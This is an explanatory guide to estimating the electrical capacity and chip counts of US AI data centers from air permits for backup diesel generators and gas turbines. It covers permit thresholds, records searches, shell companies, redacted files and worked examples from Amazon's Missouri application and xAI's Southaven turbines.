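# Estimating the size of AI data centers from air permits for onsite turbines and generators

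## What an air permit is and why an AI data center needs one

An air permit is a government authorization to build or run equipment that emits air pollution, with limits on what it may emit. A data center needs one when it burns fuel on site. Almost every large data center has backup generators, usually diesel engines that run only during tests and when the main power supply fails. Some also burn natural gas in turbines or engines for their everyday power. To get a permit, the company must tell the regulator which machines it wants to install and how large they are. Many of these applications are public, so outsiders can add up the machines' capacity to estimate how much electricity the site can draw, and from that roughly how many AI chips it holds.

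### From generators to chips

Companies rarely disclose how many chips a particular data center contains. *Methodology*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers, reports that the group lacks specific hardware details for most sites. Exceptions include the developer Crusoe, which gave a chip count for its campus in Abilene, Texas, in an impact report, and Elon Musk, who has posted about the two Colossus data centers of his company xAI. More often, an AI company rents computing from a firm such as Oracle or Amazon, and both keep the arrangement for any given building secret. Local governments may also withhold information. County officials in Virginia have signed nondisclosure agreements that cover company names, building plans and energy needs, according to CleanTechnica's *Concerned Citizens Seek Transparency About Data Centers In Virginia*.

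Chip makers publish the power rating of each chip, and a data center needs enough electricity and cooling for all its chips. That supply is hard to hide because much of the equipment that provides it stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and the equipment that burns fuel needs an air permit.

To estimate a data center's size from a permit, an analyst first adds up the nameplate capacity of the listed machines, which is their rated output in megawatts (MW). Operators usually install more capacity than the load needs so that the site can keep running when a machine fails or is being serviced. The analyst subtracts this spare capacity to get the facility load, which is all the electricity the data center draws, including cooling and losses. The analyst then divides the facility load by the peak PUE, the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, to get IT power, the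 part that reaches servers and network equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 by default. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, gives the number of chips. Because chips differ so much in performance, analysts often restate the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's computing performance.

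An error at any step carries through to the final estimate. Epoch AI treats permits as good evidence of how much backup power a company plans, but warns that plans go out of date. It checks the permits against satellite images of cooling equipment and against company statements.

### Counting generators before the AI boom

Greenpeace was using generator permits to track Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia by early 2017, before the current demand for AI chips. Amazon did not report how much power its cloud business used. According to Data Center Frontier's *Amazon Approaches 1 Gigawatt of Cloud Capacity in Virginia*, Greenpeace followed 32 Amazon projects, seven of them still in planning or construction, for which the company had sought permits for 1.56 gigawatts (GW) of backup generators. Greenpeace assumed that about one in three generators was spare and estimated a load of 1.06 GW.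 It later used permits and PUE figures to estimate the energy use of the region's wider cloud industry. Amazon vigorously disputed that report, and Data Center Frontier wrote in *Greenpeace* that some of the figures seemed to overstate the industry's energy use at the time.

Local campaigners came to the same records because of the pollution. In 2023 a staff member of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, noticed a proposal to waive air pollution requirements in Loudoun County. The state regulator would not say what the project was, so the group filed a public records request. It revealed 4,021 diesel generators for data centers, with a combined capacity of 11 GW, according to HEATED's *How grassroots climate activists are taking on Big Tech*. The statewide total is now about 26 GW, based on the Sierra Club's count in *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* of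 around 10,500 permitted generators with an average rating of 2.5 MW.

Business Insider reporters also estimated Amazon's Virginia load from permits. The Nation (2024) reports their estimate as at least 2.7 GW once the company's expansion plans are complete. Amazon's spokesman told Insider only that the estimate was "inaccurate." The reporters noted that some of the permitted data centers were still under construction and a handful had apparently not broken ground. Because permits cover what a company may build, the actual load can take years to reach the permitted total.

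### Three uses of onsite generation

Data centers use onsite generation for emergency backup, main supply, or temporary supply until they can connect to the grid. The load implied by a permit's listed generating capacity depends on which of these purposes the equipment serves.

Emergency backup is the most common use of onsite generators. The data center buys its electricity from the grid and keeps diesel generators for outages. *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026), a guide to these permits from the law firm Williams Mullen, sets out the federal limits on running them. The owner may run them for as long as a true emergency lasts, and for up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing. Up to 50 of those 100 hours may go to certain other purposes, such as a planned outage. The owner may not run them to reduce its peak demand or to earn income. In the spring and summer of 2026,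 the Department of Energy issued emergency orders under which some data centers had to run their backup generators as a last resort during extreme heat. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts those hours as emergency use. Designers often size the backup generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so a list of generators can indicate the facility's load. However, Epoch AI cautions that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

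When onsite generation is the main supply, the data center or a partner company runs a power plant at or beside the site, an arrangement also called behind-the-meter generation. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) lists several such projects, including 360 MW of gas turbines at the Abilene campus and a 4.5 GW gas plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania. Some developers report that they can build their own supply faster than they can get grid power. Because data center demand is comparatively steady and may continue around the clock, these turbines can run for most of the year.

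Some data centers need temporary onsite power because their buildings are ready before the grid connection. *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (Rives, 2026) describes a data center in Covington, Georgia, where the power company VoltaGrid planned to use 33 gas generators, totaling 90 MW, as a "bridge" for about a year. The data center's developer, ServerFarm, had separately applied for 37 backup diesel generators. Diesel generators can also provide the temporary power. S&P Global reports that a 21-building Amazon campus in North Carolina has plans for 649 diesel generators, and that the utility Duke Energy agreed to lease and operate 57 of them as the site's power source for less than a year, after which those 57 will be retired.

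A machine's type is therefore a poor guide to its use, and adding up the capacity of every machine on site can overstate the data center's load. At Covington, the gas generators and the diesels serve the same data center, so adding them together would count much of its load twice.

### Who issues permits, and what decides the type

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and the EPA's regulations set minimum requirements for permits. State and local agencies issue most of the permits for data centers, as EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* explains. A program called New Source Review requires a company to get a construction permit before it builds. Large sources of air pollution also need an operating permit, called a Title V permit after the part of the Act that created it.

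A site's potential to emit determines which of these it needs. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, defines this as the most of a pollutant that the site could release, given its design and planned operation. Pollution controls and restrictions on hours or fuel count as part of the design if the government can enforce them. The site's actual emissions in a given year don't affect its potential to emit. For turbines and generators, the most important pollutant is usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form during combustion and contribute to ozone.

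A turbine for main supply could in principle run all 8,760 hours of the year, and the calculation has to assume it will unless a permit limits the hours. For emergency generators, which nobody expects to run continuously, EPA guidance from 1995 suggests a default of 500 hours a year, though an agency can adjust this case by case. Suppose a data center has 20 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, emitting 6 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. At 500 hours a year, one generator could emit a little over 8 tons annually and all 20 about 165 tons.

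A source is major if its potential to emit reaches a threshold, and minor otherwise. The threshold depends on the permit and the local air quality. For construction in areas that meet the national air quality standards, it is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, or 100 tons for listed industries, including large fossil-fuel plants that generate electricity from steam. Gas turbines without a steam cycle generally fall under the 250-ton threshold. The default for operating permits is 100 tons, according to EPA's *Who Has to Obtain a Title V Permit?*, and areas with bad air have lower thresholds. A National Academies table based on the rules of 2001–2002 shows thresholds as low as 10 tons, and Valley Air District's *Title V Operating Permits* confirms that the 10-ton threshold still applies in California's San Joaquin Valley.

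| Permit or review | Where it applies | NOx threshold (tons per year) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, new major source | Areas that meet the standards | 250; 100 for listed industries | eCFR |
| Construction, new major source | Areas that fail the standards | 100, before any lower local limit | National Academies |
| Construction, change at an existing major source | Both | 40 | National Academies |
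| Operating permit (Title V) | Default | 100 | EPA |
| Operating permit (Title V) | Serious, severe and extreme ozone areas | 50, 25 and 10 | National Academies |

EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* lists the requirements for a new major source in an area with clean air: an air quality analysis, an analysis of additional impacts, public involvement, and best available control technology. Best available control technology is legally an emission limit. The permitting agency sets it case by case at the largest reduction it considers achievable, after weighing energy, environmental and economic impacts. A turbine or large engine may need selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most NOx from exhaust, to meet the limit.

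Developers can often avoid needing a major-source permit by accepting enforceable limits, and they have good reason to, since a minor permit costs less and arrives sooner. If the owner of the 20 diesel generators in the example agreed to run each for no more than 300 hours a year, the potential to emit would drop from 165 tons to about 99, just under the threshold for an operating permit. Regulators call a facility limited in this way a synthetic minor source. Williams Mullen reports that most emergency generators at large data centers operate under permits of this kind. Not every developer takes this route, however. In *Building More Data Centers Requires More Pollution Controls*, Main recalls commenting in 2019 on a proposed major-source permit for a Digital Realty data center in Virginia.

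Under a synthetic limit, the tonnage in the permit tends to reflect the threshold and is a poor guide to the size of the data center, so an analyst needs the list of machines. Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026) found that four out of five Virginia data center permits since 2023 allow between 94 and 100 tons of NOx. Exhaust controls make tonnage an even weaker indicator of size, because a device that removes 90 percent of the NOx allows ten times as many generator-hours under the same cap. The Sierra Club points to a permit from October 2025 that authorizes 260 diesel generators for five Digital Realty buildings in Sterling.

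Developers are not supposed to get under a threshold by dividing one site into several. Federal rules treat equipment as a single source if it belongs to the same industrial grouping, sits on contiguous or adjacent land and is under common control. Common control becomes contentious when a separate power company owns some of the generators. Campaigners in Covington argued that the gas and diesel generators belonged under one major permit. Opponents made the same argument about the campus in North Carolina, where regulators approved two separate permits on August 28, 2026. When a site's equipment is split between two permits, an analyst who finds only one will miss some of it.

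### What a permit file contains

The company first submits an application, which is often the most informative document. Epoch AI's researchers have found applications that include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the name of the facility's owner, in addition to the number of machines and their ratings. The permitting agency then prepares a draft permit and its own review, which analyzes the effect on air quality. Current federal rules, summarized in EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), require the permitting agency to open the company's information and its own analysis to public inspection, advertise this prominently in the area, and take comments for 30 days.

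In practice, states apply the rule differently. According to the Sierra Club, a Virginia data center with less than 100 tons of NOx emissions is exempt from the public notice requirement. Many states also offer general permits and permits-by-rule, which set standard terms for categories of similar equipment, so a company only has to show that its machines qualify. The EPA has proposed dropping the federal minimum for minor sources and leaving public notice to the states. The final rule is expected in 2027, according to *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

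The final permit lists the equipment that the company may install and the limits on its use. Regulators usually revise or replace it later, because data centers grow and owners change their plans. For example, Virginia's regulator issued Amazon a *Stationary Source Permit to Construct and Operate* (2024) for emergency diesel generators in Northern Virginia. It identifies the buildings by code and street address, and it replaced a permit from February 2023. An analyst who uses only the earlier permit may count the wrong generators, but comparing the two shows what the company added or dropped.

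Compliance records come after installation. Many permits require an exhaust test soon after the generators start up, and some require the company to notify the agency when it installs or first operates them. If a permit caps fuel use or operating hours, the company has to keep records of both. These records show more reliably than an application that the machines exist and run.

Some developers also install or run equipment before it has an air permit. When local activists sent aerial photographs to the state in the summer of 2026, ServerFarm had installed 36 of its 37 diesel generators in Covington without a permit, and VoltaGrid was installing gas generators there without one. At xAI's Colossus data centers in the Memphis area, turbines ran before they had permits, so outsiders had to count them by other means.

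## Finding the permit file, and what to do when it is hidden or missing

The United States has no public register of planned data centers, and many state and local agencies hold their permit files. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how three people at the energy data company Cleanview spent most of a summer building a first list, partly by reading hundreds of permit files. Looking up a single site is much quicker if the address is known. But companies have had some files redacted, regulators have approved some machines without public notice, and some sites have no file.

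### Searching state and county records

In most of the country, the state's environmental department holds the permit file, but in some places a county or regional air agency does. The street address is the most reliable search term, because a project's name and legal owner can change during development and the operator's name may not appear in the file.

Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) lists each site's name, registration number, county, permit type, permit date and regional office. The number after the hyphen in each registration identifies the application, so Amazon's site 73741-23 in Prince William County has probably been through many earlier filings, which could show how it grew. Some sites have several entries. Digital Realty's Ashburn campus has three, dated from 2013 to 2017, and Microsoft's East Coast Data Center has one for construction and another for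 operation. An analyst should gather every entry with the same registration number before counting generators, since two permits may cover the same ones. The list leaves out pending applications, so for a new project it is worth asking the regional office as well.

In other states, the analyst may have to search a database that covers every industry. Cleanview used Texas's database of Title V operating permits and California counties' archives of environmental reviews. Many databases can filter by industry code. Data centers usually come under 518210 in the current North American classification, or 7374 in an older one that many air agencies still use. Turbines that belong to a separate power company are more likely to be under an electricity generation code, so it is worth searching under those codes too.

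Public notices can also help an analyst find the permit file. According to the EPA, a notice typically gives the permit number, the facility's name and address, and a contact person. Some agencies attach the draft permit and their technical review. Federal rules require the agency to send a copy of the notice to the EPA's regional office, so an analyst can also ask there.

If the documents are not online, the next step is a public records request. The request should identify the site by address and registration number, since an agency may have nothing filed under the name of the AI company. It should ask for:

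- the application, including its emission calculations and any site plan
- the agency's review and every version of the permit
- pending and withdrawn applications
- notices of installation, test results and operating logs

EPA guidance issued in April 2026 lets a facility renew its operating permit without resubmitting terms that have not changed (Johansson 2026, *Title V and the Public Health Role of Permit Plans*). A renewal application may therefore not list every machine, in which case the analyst will need the original.

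### From a shell company to the operator

Developers often apply through a company they created for a single project. Cleanview gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belongs to Meta. xAI's affiliates are CTC Property LLC in Memphis and MZX Tech LLC in Southaven, so a search for "xAI" alone can miss both files.

The application is the first place to look for the parent company. It normally names a responsible official and a contact, whose job titles or email addresses may reveal the owner. The state's business registry lists the shell company's registered agent and sometimes its officers. County land records show who bought the site, and zoning files show who represented the project at public meetings. If the parent company or one of its business partners is publicly traded, its securities filings may name the shell company.

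Platypus Development LLC held the permit for a large data center in Mesa, Arizona, and reporters at Business Insider matched it to Apple through a Securities and Exchange Commission filing. *American Data Centers* (2025), a blogger's analysis of the reporters' dataset, reproduces the entry with a link to the filing. The dataset contains roughly 740 applicant names but only about 345 parent brands, so each brand appears under about two names on average.

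Some names are harder to trace. Nova Mango Farms LLC received a permit for a site in Prince William County in February 2024, and Virginia DEQ lists it under that name alone. Cleanview's *Developed by NOVA MANGO FARMS LLC* adds that the site covers 254 acres and has a 578,290-square-foot building, but also names only the LLC as developer. The county's land records and site plans are the next places to look. Without knowing who operates such a site, an analyst can still estimate its power but cannot attribute its chips to any company.

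Even when the owner is known, someone else may be using the chips. Digital Realty, which holds several of the Virginia permits, rents space in its data centers to other companies. In New Jersey, DataOne is building a data center that will supply computing to Microsoft through another company, Nebius. An air permit for such a site identifies whoever is responsible for the generators, so the analyst needs a lease, a contract announcement or a securities filing to identify the user.

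Applications for tax breaks and other local incentives can be more specific than air permits. xAI occupies part of a shared data center in Atlanta, where a permit for the building's generators would not show xAI's portion. Globaia puts xAI's cluster there at 11,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 1,448 older A100s, based on documents that Business Insider obtained and that had been submitted to Develop Fulton, the county's development authority.

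### Business Insider's national collection

Business Insider has assembled the broadest collection of these permits. Its reporters asked all 50 states and Washington, DC, for the air permits that cover backup generators at data centers. The first version of the dataset had 1,240 sites first permitted by the end of 2024. Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) reports that 34 states issued permits for another 176 data centers in 2025, the most in any year since the first such permit in 1976. Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you with our new interactive tracker* (2026) maps all 1,416 data centers, which are in 45 states and Washington, DC.

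For each site, the reporters recorded the applicant, the parent company, the address, the generators' ratings, the emission limits and the name of the source document. They used the ratings to estimate the site's electricity use. Readers can search the map by address, county or parent company, so it is a good place to check whether a site has a permit before asking a state for the file.

An estimate still requires the permits themselves. In the Mesa entry, the reporters' notes list 69 generators rated at about 357,000 horsepower (266 MW) in total, but the total recorded for the site is 249,715 horsepower (186 MW). The notes and the recorded total may come from different versions of the permit, and an analyst would have to read the originals to find out which is current.

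Companies have also disputed the reporters' counts. Meta told Business Insider that it has 28 US data centers, ten fewer than the reporters found, and that some of the others are offices. The reporters included those sites because their permits carried industry codes associated with data centers. The disputed sites account for only 0.2 percent of Meta's estimated total power. Equinix reports 79 data centers built or under construction, but the reporters found permits for only 56. Some of the missing permits may be in a landlord's name, though Equinix did not give a reason.

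The collection has a more serious gap for large AI sites because it relies on backup generators. Meta had permits for four data centers with their own power plants, but the dataset omits two of them because Meta disclosed no plans to install backup generators there. Business Insider warns that xAI's Memphis complex and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana look far smaller in its data than they are.

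For these sites, the analyst should look for the power plant's permit. Business Insider found at least 20 permits for dedicated plants issued by the end of 2025, and marks the data centers they serve with an asterisk. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an environmental group, has a longer list because it includes plants still being planned. It counts 74 gas plants that would connect directly to data centers, 71 new and three expansions. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that 32 of them are in Texas, and that the group estimated their emissions from applications, draft permits and final permits. The list covers only plants of at least 100 MW, so smaller ones need a separate search.

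### When the capacity is redacted

Companies can ask a regulator to withhold parts of a permit file as trade secrets. Business Insider received fully or partially redacted permits for 17 of Google's 53 data centers and four of Meta's 38, and says its power estimates for both companies are probably too low. Because redactions affect a larger share of Google's sites, adding up only the visible capacity would make Google look smaller relative to its competitors than it is.

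The emission limits are the first substitute to try, because they may be in the same file. The Clean Air Act's protection for trade secrets does not extend to emission data, so an agency may release the permitted tons even when it hides the generators' ratings. The same exception can give a requester grounds to appeal. If the file also shows the hours of operation and the emission rate that the company assumed, the analyst can work backward to the capacity:

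capacity in kilowatts = annual emissions in grams ÷ (hours per year × grams per kilowatt-hour)

Suppose a permit allows 90 tons of NOx a year, and the company assumed that every generator would run for 100 hours and emit 6 grams per kilowatt-hour. The total capacity is then about 136 MW. At 3 grams per kilowatt-hour it would be twice that, so the estimate depends on knowing the rate the company used. If the company chose the tonnage to stay below a threshold, and the generators could exceed that threshold by running for all their permitted hours, the result is only a minimum.

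Other records can show the number and size of the generators directly. An earlier version of the permit may be unredacted. Building plans filed with the county often show the generator yard, and diesel tank registrations may list one tank per generator. Satellite images taken after installation can confirm the count. If the analyst can also identify the generator model, the manufacturer's published rating gives the missing capacity.

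### Texas permits that need no public notice

Texas has approved generators and turbines at data centers through permits by rule and similar standard permits. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, reports in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* that these permits require no environmental study, public notice or comment period. It found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received them since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, an average of about 55 per site.

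More than half of those data centers estimated their annual NOx emissions at just under the level that would have triggered a fuller review. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) gives the example of a CyrusOne site in Whitney with hundreds of generators, which estimated 249.1 tons against a limit of 250. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state regulator, told Floodlight that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation.

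These permits are public records, and Floodlight has analyzed them, but it is hard to learn that they exist. An analyst who waits for a notice will miss them, and needs to search the state's records by county, address and company name. The operating permit is a good alternative, because a site that avoided notice before construction may still emit enough to need one. Cleanview searched the state's Title V database and found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, under the name Longhorn Data Center.

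The first permit may also cover only a small part of the planned site. Near San Antonio, the developer Vantage obtained minor permits for 22 diesel generators and is now seeking to operate more than 80. Stargate's developers received minor permits, then applied the next year for a major permit to add turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that Stargate's approach could violate federal policy on treating a project as a whole. James Doty, who spent nearly 30 years at the Texas regulator, doubted that the developers had decided to expand at the last minute.

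An analyst can guard against this by checking what the developer has told investors and customers. Floodlight reports that in May 2025 Stargate's developers were circulating promotional material that described contracts for 1.2 GW of power by the end of the year. Cleanview often found a project's exact capacity and the timing of each phase in the investor presentations of publicly traded companies. Such plans can change, and a company looking for tenants has a reason to be optimistic, but the plans help show whether a first permit covers a whole campus or only its first building.

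### Fuel cells and machines without a permit

An analyst may find no list of machines for a data center that uses fuel cells. Fuel cells generate electricity from gas without burning it and emit far less of the pollution that damages health. Depending on the state's rules, a large installation might need only a minor air permit, or none.

At its site in Vineland, New Jersey, for example, DataOne first applied for an air permit for more than 30 large gas engines, and the state found several deficiencies in the application. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reports that DataOne withdrew the application in May 2026 and now plans to use 300 MW of Bloom fuel cells. The state regulator told Floodlight that it had issued no permits for power generators at the site and had no applications under review. By then, DataOne had already brought fuel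 cells onto the site without permission, so the city had ordered it to stop work.

The lack of an application does not prove that the fuel cells need no air permit, because DataOne was also running gas generators that did need one. Floodlight counted 62 generators, each about the size of a tractor-trailer. Buckheit said the company should have had a final permit before bringing them in. DataOne did not answer questions about the generators but said it was committed to meeting all permitting requirements.

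Other records help fill the gap at Vineland. The withdrawn application shows what the company planned to build, and the state's comments on it are public. At a planning board meeting, a Bloom official testified that the completed fuel cells could emit more than 2 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year. If all 300 MW ran all year, that would be about 760 pounds per megawatt-hour, roughly what a fuel cell emits when it converts a little over half of the gas's energy into electricity. The testimony is consistent with the plant running near full power around the clock.

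Gas supply records are another option for fuel cells, which need a large and steady flow of fuel. The Congressional Research Service notes that data centers may need permits to connect to natural gas pipelines and the electric grid. A pipeline's size gives only an upper limit on the generation it feeds, since the developer may have left room for expansion.

For the unpermitted generators, Floodlight relied on maintenance logs and thermal drone footage. The logs suggest that the first machines started up in October 2025, and neighbors began complaining about the noise the following month. The footage appeared to show 25 generators running in late June 2026 and at least 45 of the 62 on a later flight. Floodlight did not publish the generators' ratings, so these counts cannot be converted into megawatts without identifying the model.

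Regulators sometimes exempt equipment they consider temporary, as Mississippi did with xAI's turbines in Southaven, so a missing permit does not always mean the company broke the rules. The regulator's letters about the exemption may be the only official record of the exempted equipment.

### The proposal to end federal notice requirements

In July 2026, the EPA proposed dropping the federal notice requirement for minor permits, and the proposal drew more than 4,200 comments before the August 21 deadline, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026). Johansson reports that it was still a proposal as of November 28, so the existing requirement remains in force.

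The EPA bases its case on the wording of the Clean Air Act, which explicitly requires public participation for major permits. For minor sources, the Act requires states to regulate construction only "as necessary" to meet the national air quality standards, and the EPA does not believe public comment is generally necessary for that. The agency's current regulation, from 1973, applies the same notice requirements to major and minor sources.

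Industry groups and some states support the change. Rives reports that the Petroleum Alliance of Oklahoma, a trade group, argued that the change would make permitting more efficient and predictable without weakening environmental protection. Ohio's regulator, which already allows 30 days for comments on all its construction permits, said it could continue to do so but wanted freedom to adapt the process for minor and general permits. South Carolina's regulator wrote that it takes public involvement seriously but that a uniform federal mandate is neither lawful nor appropriate.

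Opponents argue that facilities with minor permits can still pollute heavily. In *EPN Comments on Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network points in particular to facilities that stay below the major threshold by accepting limits on their emissions. It argues that public review helps catch errors in the emission calculations, the limits and the classification of the source. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that the EPA has not released the data behind its assertions. In a joint comment quoted by Rives, 193 local groups said they often learn about new facilities only after construction has begun.

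The discovery of the unpermitted generators in Covington, Georgia, supports the opponents' point about oversight, because the local group Sustainable Newton might not have been watching the site without a public notice. The state posted the notice about the project in November 2025, as federal law required, and this led the group to investigate. Its president photographed the site the following June, and the photographs led to the drone flight that exposed the generators.

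However, the federal requirement has not guaranteed notice in Texas or Virginia, two of the largest data center markets. Ending it would matter most in states that now announce minor permits and would choose to stop. The change would also be gradual, because the rule would not require states to amend their existing notice provisions.

If a state stops publishing notices, an analyst can regularly search its permit database or file repeated records requests for new applications under the relevant industry codes. A project may appear even earlier in local planning records, since a developer often needs a zoning change before it can build. Cleanview found many projects through local journalists who had attended county meetings. In New Albany, Ohio, such reporting can lead to a public list of all planned projects.

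## Reading the application: machines, ratings, hours and emission limits

An air permit application usually contains a list of machines, the makers' data sheets, an emissions calculation, and the limits the company wants in its permit. The machine list gives the site's generating capacity directly. Readers can use the other documents to check that figure, and sometimes to estimate it when the ratings are missing.

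### A backup generator application

Amazon Data Services' *Application for Federally Enforceable Section (6) Construction Permit* (2026) covers a new data center in New Florence, Missouri. The company's consultant, Ramboll, prepared it in March 2026. It identifies the site as STL100 and "Project Elkhorn," two names worth searching for in county records. Every generator on the list is a Caterpillar diesel:

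| Model | Number | Electrical output, each (kW) | Engine power, each (hp) | Total electrical output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3516E | 476 | 2,750 | 4,043 | 1,309 |
| 3516C | 4 | 1,600 | 2,360 | 6.4 |
| C13 | 1 | 400 | 609 | 0.4 |
| C9 | 2 | 250 | 398 | 0.5 |

The total is about 1,316 MW. Amazon calls the 476 large units "critical generators." The other seven probably serve support buildings, and leaving them out would barely change the estimate.

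The machine list doesn't give the number of buildings, but the file mentions 17 diesel storage tanks, one per building. The 476 generators divide evenly into 28 per building, or 77 MW, which suggests that Amazon plans to repeat one design. This is an inference, because the company had not yet assigned generators to buildings and entered "TBD" in that field. A site drawing shows the approximate positions of the buildings and generators, which can be compared with satellite images once construction starts.

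A reader can check the ratings against the fuel figures. At full load, each large generator burns 194 gallons of diesel an hour, which contains 26.77 million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. Dividing that by the 2,750 kW rating gives the heat rate, which is the fuel energy needed to produce one kilowatt-hour. The result is about 9,700 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which is normal for a large diesel generator. A result of 6,000 or 15,000 would point to an error in the rating or the fuel figure.

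Operating hours need more careful reading because they can be calculated from an emission limit. Amazon asked for a limit of 99 tons of NOx a year for the whole site, just under the 100-ton threshold for an operating permit. Ramboll then used a spreadsheet function to calculate that all 483 generators could run at full load for 88.98 hours each before reaching 99 tons. The application also limits each generator to 500 hours, but running the whole fleet for that long would produce about 556 tons, so the site would reach its NOx limit much sooner.

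Neither figure predicts how much the generators will run. Amazon told a reporter that it runs its Oregon generators for only 12 hours a year in routine operation (Ehrlich, 2026, *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*).

The 89 hours also depend on pollution controls. With SCR, each large generator would emit at most 4.39 pounds of NOx an hour, compared with 52.92 pounds without it. If Amazon left out the SCR, the same 99 tons would allow the fleet to run less than eight hours a year.

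Other permits limit the total hours the whole fleet can run or the fuel it can burn. Williams Mullen gives the example of 50 generators that share 3,000 hours a year. That is an average of 60 hours each, which an outage of two and a half days would use up. Anyone who took 3,000 hours as the limit for each generator would mistake these backup machines for an everyday power supply.

### Engine power, electrical output and standby ratings

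A generator set consists of an engine and an electrical generator, each with its own power figure. Caterpillar's data sheet for the 3516E lists an engine power of 4,043 horsepower (3,015 kW). The set delivers only 2,750 kW of electricity because the cooling fan takes 161 horsepower and the generator loses about 5 percent of what remains.

Using engine power for all 476 units would give 1,435 MW, about 10 percent too high. Reading the horsepower figure as kilowatts would give 1,924 MW, 47 percent too high. Data sheets usually write electrical output as "ekW" and engine power as "bhp," for brake horsepower. If a permit gives only horsepower, multiplying by 0.68 gives a fair estimate of the electrical kilowatts for a generator like this one. Apple's permit in Mesa, Arizona, has a recorded total of 249,715 horsepower, which would represent about 170 MW of electricity by this method. A plain unit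 conversion would give 186 MW.

Kilowatts can also refer to engine power. ADEM's *Synthetic Minor Operating Permit* (2025), which Alabama's environmental regulator issued for the Dotier data center in Montgomery, describes its "Group 5" equipment as an emergency engine above 2,237 kW, or 3,000 horsepower. Both figures give the same engine power in different units. They are the lower limit of a size class, so the engine could be much larger. At the Caterpillar ratio, an engine at that limit would supply about 2,040 kW of electricity.

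A machine's rating also depends on how it will be used. Caterpillar rates the 3516E at 2,750 kW for "mission critical standby," and according to its data sheet, this version of the engine may not be re-rated for prime or continuous use. A standby rating applies to machines that run occasionally, during outages and tests. Makers generally give a lower rating to an engine that runs all year. If a company proposes to use diesels as a temporary main supply, the analyst should therefore look for a prime or continuous rating before adding up their capacity.

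Altitude and fuel can lower the output further. The 3516E can deliver its full power up to 2,461 feet, but at 5,000 feet in normal temperatures it loses about 8 percent. Amazon also wants permission to burn renewable diesel, which according to Caterpillar can reduce an engine's power by up to 5 percent because it is less dense.

Some permits also restrict the load on each generator. As Williams Mullen explains, a company can install controls that keep its generators below full output, and the regulator may then accept a lower emission rate. Raising the output later would probably require a major permit modification. At these sites, the permitted load is a better measure of usable capacity than the rating on the data sheet.

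### A turbine application

xAI's affiliate MZX Tech submitted the turbine application for xAI's site in Southaven, Mississippi. *Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant related to xAI*, an article in Desoto County News, lists 41 permanent gas turbines: 17 Solar PGM-130s, 16 Solar Titan 350s and eight ProEnergy 6000PEs. Together they would have a continuous generating capacity of about 1.2 GW. The turbines are to be the data center's main power supply, and the capacity figure does not depend on a standby rating.

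The company proposed to control pollution with low-NOx combustion, SCR to remove most of the remaining NOx, and catalysts that oxidize carbon monoxide. It proposed no cooling towers and no black-start engines, which are small generators that can start a power plant when the grid is down.

Where an application does list such engines, they should be left out of the total because they serve the power plant, not the data center. Other equipment may burn fuel without generating electricity. The contents list of Will-Power's *NOI Air Permit Application* (2026), for a gas power plant in Eagle Mountain, Utah, includes line heaters and a fire pump engine alongside the turbines and gas engines. Adding up every item with a fuel or horsepower figure would count the heaters and the pump engine as generating capacity.

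Turbines produce less power in hot weather, because warm air is thinner and less of it passes through the machine. Makers usually state nameplate capacity for air at 59°F and sea level, and Mississippi summers are rarely that cool. A state order on the turbines already at Southaven therefore gives both the nameplate capacity and the expected local output of each unit, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026). The nameplate figure is useful for identifying the turbine model, but the local output is a better starting point for estimating how much power the data center can draw.

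The permit sets NOx limits for three blocks of turbines. Gauld and colleagues list the hourly limits as 1.45, 3.05 and 3.74 pounds per turbine, averaged over three hours and excluding startup and shutdown. The annual limits are 5.60, 11.38 and 15.47 tons per turbine, including startup and shutdown. Hourly limits like these are closely tied to turbine size, so they can help estimate it when a file lacks the ratings.

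### Revisions, phases and machines that are not there

Amazon's Missouri application contains conflicting generator lists. It describes the four 1.6 MW generators as model 3516C in one table and 3512C in another. An appendix contains a supplier's quotation for exhaust controls on 400 engines running 100 hours a year. The quotation lists the project as "AWS 2026 Units" and the location only as "USA," so it probably covers a purchase for several Amazon sites. The count to use is 476, which appears in the summary, the specifications and the emission calculations.

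Even that count is only a plan. Amazon had left the engines' year of manufacture blank and was still considering three suppliers of exhaust controls. The summary and project description give no construction dates for individual buildings, and the permit could authorize all 17 long before the last one opens. Until there is evidence of installation, 1,316 MW is the most Amazon might build under this application.

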